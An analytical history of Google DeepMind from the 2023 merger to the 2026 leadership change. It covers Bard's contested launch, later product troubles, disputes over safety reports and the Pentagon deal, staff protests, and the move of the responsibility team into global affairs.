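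Google Brain had been one team within Google Research. Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind* that only that team joined DeepMind. The rest of Google Research stayed separate under James Manyika, a senior vice president, and continued to work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and responsible AI. Some of Google's specialists in the harms of AI therefore remained outside the unit that would build its most capable models.

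In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023), the unit's chief executive, told staff that Eli Collins would join his leadership team as vice president of product and that the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani would report to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research. Because of that role, and because its members would come from the company's own teams, the board was no substitute for the ethics board promised in 2014.

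Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist. Pichai called this an "elevated role" and had Dean report directly to him. Two unnamed people told Alba and Love of Bloomberg that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, because Dean kept his access to Pichai and a say in the direction of research while Hassabis took charge of the staff. Dean's first project was a series of multimodal models, which can work with images or sound as well as text. Google released them as Gemini.

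Hassabis told staff that the unit needed to work faster, collaborate better and make decisions more simply. He and Pichai also promised more computing power and responsible development. Neither mentioned OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier, but Alba and Love described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Their explanation fits the timing and the choice of teams. People inside the company tended to see DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products, while Google Research had invented the transformer, the technology behind both ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard.

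The merger seems to have delivered the promised computing power, at least in part. In a podcast interview in April 2026, Hassabis said that the merger had brought together talent from around the company and given his researchers computing resources that DeepMind had lacked, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). He also said that he spoke to Pichai every day. But a month later, Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) described researchers waiting in line for computing power. Google was also supplying chips to outside companies such as Anthropic, so its own scientists had to compete with paying customers.

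### What Google's staff said about safety

The day before the merger, Bloomberg published a much less flattering account of responsible development at Google. Love and Alba (2023) reported in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that the company was giving ethics less priority as it tried to catch up with OpenAI. They drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, according to the copy in Insurance Journal.

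Much of their story was about how Google had decided to release Bard. Google scored new products on their readiness in several categories. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a product still needed 100% in areas such as child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. In February 2023, an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Some testers complained that Bard's answers were physically dangerous. One said that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash.

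The following month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled the reviewers. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She didn't dispute that her reviewers had judged Bard unready. They evidently had no power to block the launch.

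Two employees also said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, sensitive subjects and Google Cloud. A Google spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in it. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Love and Alba's account of the Bard episode is well supported because they had documents and Gennai confirmed part of it. Their claim that Google's ethics staff were demoralised is harder to assess, since unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters. The story concerned Google's staff and never mentioned DeepMind, so it is good evidence about the company that was about to absorb DeepMind more fully, but not about how DeepMind's own scientists handled risk.

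### Product launches after the merger

In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams building models in Google Research would join Google DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams there, which the merger had left separate, would move too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai also told staff that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and investing more in "red team" testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

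Google launched AI Overviews the next month, putting AI-written answers above some search results. The launch came one day after OpenAI announced a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, and the feature soon began giving people embarrassing advice, according to Bloomberg Law. By 24 May, Axios (2024) was reporting a growing backlash as the answers reached all US users. Any testing Google had done failed to prevent obvious errors in its best-known product.

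The June 2024 Businessweek feature on Google DeepMind described a unit under strain. Some researchers were frustrated by guidelines they felt had been forced on them from above, according to PYMNTS. Repeated problems with Gemini made the fatigue worse.

PYMNTS doesn't explain what the guidelines covered, so the complaint is hard to interpret. If they dictated which products to work on, that would suggest commercial priorities were crowding out research. If they required safety checks before a release, that would suggest Google had tightened its procedures and some scientists disliked it. The complaint shows that researchers had lost some freedom, but it isn't evidence that Google had neglected safety.

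Hassabis's reply was more about the technology than the rules. He said generative AI was "different from normal technology products" because the underlying systems behaved differently and had their own strengths and weaknesses. Google's product teams were learning to handle software that could behave strangely in public. This is a fair description of the difficulty, and also a reason to test such software for longer before releasing it, which was hard to do while matching OpenAI's pace.

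### Google's recovery in November 2025

By late 2025 the merger looked like a success. In *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, Bergen and Purnell (2025) reported that Google had answered years of claims that it was behind. Gemini 3 Pro had topped two closely watched rankings: LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions across many subjects. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM" (large language model).

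Alphabet's market value had also risen by nearly $1 trillion since mid-October. Anthropic had agreed to use as many as a million of Google's specialised AI chips, and Meta was reportedly in talks to use them. Quarterly revenue at Google's cloud business had grown by 34% to $15.2 billion.

Bergen and Purnell also gave reasons for caution. Google's cloud business was still third, behind Amazon's and Microsoft's. Its Gemini app had 73 million downloads in October, against 93 million for ChatGPT. Google said 650 million people used the app, while OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The reporters gave no time period for Google's figure, so the two may not be comparable.

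They described the 2023 consolidation under Hassabis as one of the risks Google had taken to recover. They wrote that DeepMind's earlier research in areas such as protein folding had led to new commercial strategies and a Nobel prize but had contributed little to Google's profits. Since the merger, the unit had concentrated "almost squarely" on the general-purpose models that Google needed to keep up with OpenAI and Microsoft. They also mentioned a "botched rollout" of an image-generation product and credited Hassabis with helping to keep important engineers despite rivals' multimillion-dollar offers.

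Gemini 3 is the part of this evidence most relevant to the merger, because the merged unit built it. Much of the rest has other causes. Google began designing its AI chips more than a decade earlier, and a favourable court ruling had just spared it a breakup. Even for Gemini, nobody can know how well two separate laboratories would have done with the same money and computing power. The story was about Google's competitive position and didn't cover whether the company had kept its safety promises.

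### The disputed safety report and the Pentagon agreement

One of those promises was already in dispute. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. On 9 April, Beatrice Nolan and Jeremy Kahn wrote in Fortune about the promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies agreed to be open about how they assess the risks of their most powerful models.

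Google answered that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because even if Google tested the model thoroughly, people outside the company couldn't judge the results until it published them, when the public was already using the model. Google had first released it as "experimental", much as it had called Bard an experiment two years earlier. That label may lower users' expectations, but it doesn't reduce the harm a model could do.

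The dispute over military work was different because Google had changed its promise. In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, it adopted AI principles that included a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that commitment in February 2025. Its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers the use of Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The agreement therefore didn't break the principles in force at the time, but it would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 version.

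More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the deal, had spent months arguing against it internally and had tried to enlist Dean. But Nolan also reported that many employees had barely noticed the agreement, so the letter doesn't measure opinion across Google.

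The company had commercial reasons to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google could expect to lose business, and possibly suffer worse, if it also refused.

In May 2026 a group of DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Even if the campaign succeeds, it may do little about military contracts. If British law compels Google to recognise the union, the company would have to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and staff would need its agreement to negotiate about anything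 else.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

By August 2026, Google was trailing OpenAI and Anthropic again, and its most powerful new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. On 5 August, Hassabis handed Google DeepMind over to Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He kept his post at Isomorphic Labs.

Dean's departure became public within minutes. He was leaving to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and Google would invest in it, according to Axios. Dean set up the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A Google spokesperson said Dean's exit and Hassabis's move were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

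Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". There is some support for this in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (Constantin, 2026), which cited a Semafor report that he had been withdrawing from daily management for a year and handing consumer AI and Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. However, an engineer described the same process to Nolan as the company slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. The handover could have looked much the same whether he wanted it or Google was easing him out.

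Gemini's delays are another likely reason. Three engineers told Nolan that Google had not given coding enough priority, and one said it had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been pressing for faster work since at least April, when he addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall. Constantin also described an account in which Hassabis demanded and won more control after the failed image-generation launch of 2024. If that account is right, he would have been more clearly responsible for later problems.

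A third explanation is that Google wanted its AI leaders in one place. Bloomberg reported on 6 August that researchers from the two merged laboratories still worked on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both laboratories. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important coding project, had both moved to California. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power wasn't shifting to California and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. But the executive in charge of Gemini now worked at Google's headquarters, which matters more to the unit's main product than the number of senior people in London. If Bloomberg's sources were right, the merger had still not simplified decisions as Hassabis had promised in 2023.

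These explanations are compatible, and the delays probably made the other changes more urgent. Google had pledged to spend as much as $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, so Pichai had good reason to want closer control of the unit building its models. Some outsiders also suggested a disagreement about research. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Hassabis cared more about long-term research such as world models, which simulate how an environment behaves, than about catching up in coding. This is plausible given Hassabis's scientific interests, but Shipper gave no inside evidence.

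It is unclear whether Bergen wrote Bloomberg's report on the move to California. The Straits Times' copy, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), names no reporter, and the newest story on Fortune's page of his work is from December 2025. His only confirmed 2026 story that touches on DeepMind is the January report from Davos.

The reorganisation soon extended to safety staff. In late August Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological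 or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the change to early September.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Pichai had used similar reasoning in 2024, when he moved responsibility staff into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. The team can still run its tests from another division, but it will depend more on the Gemini teams to share new models early enough for the results to affect a release.
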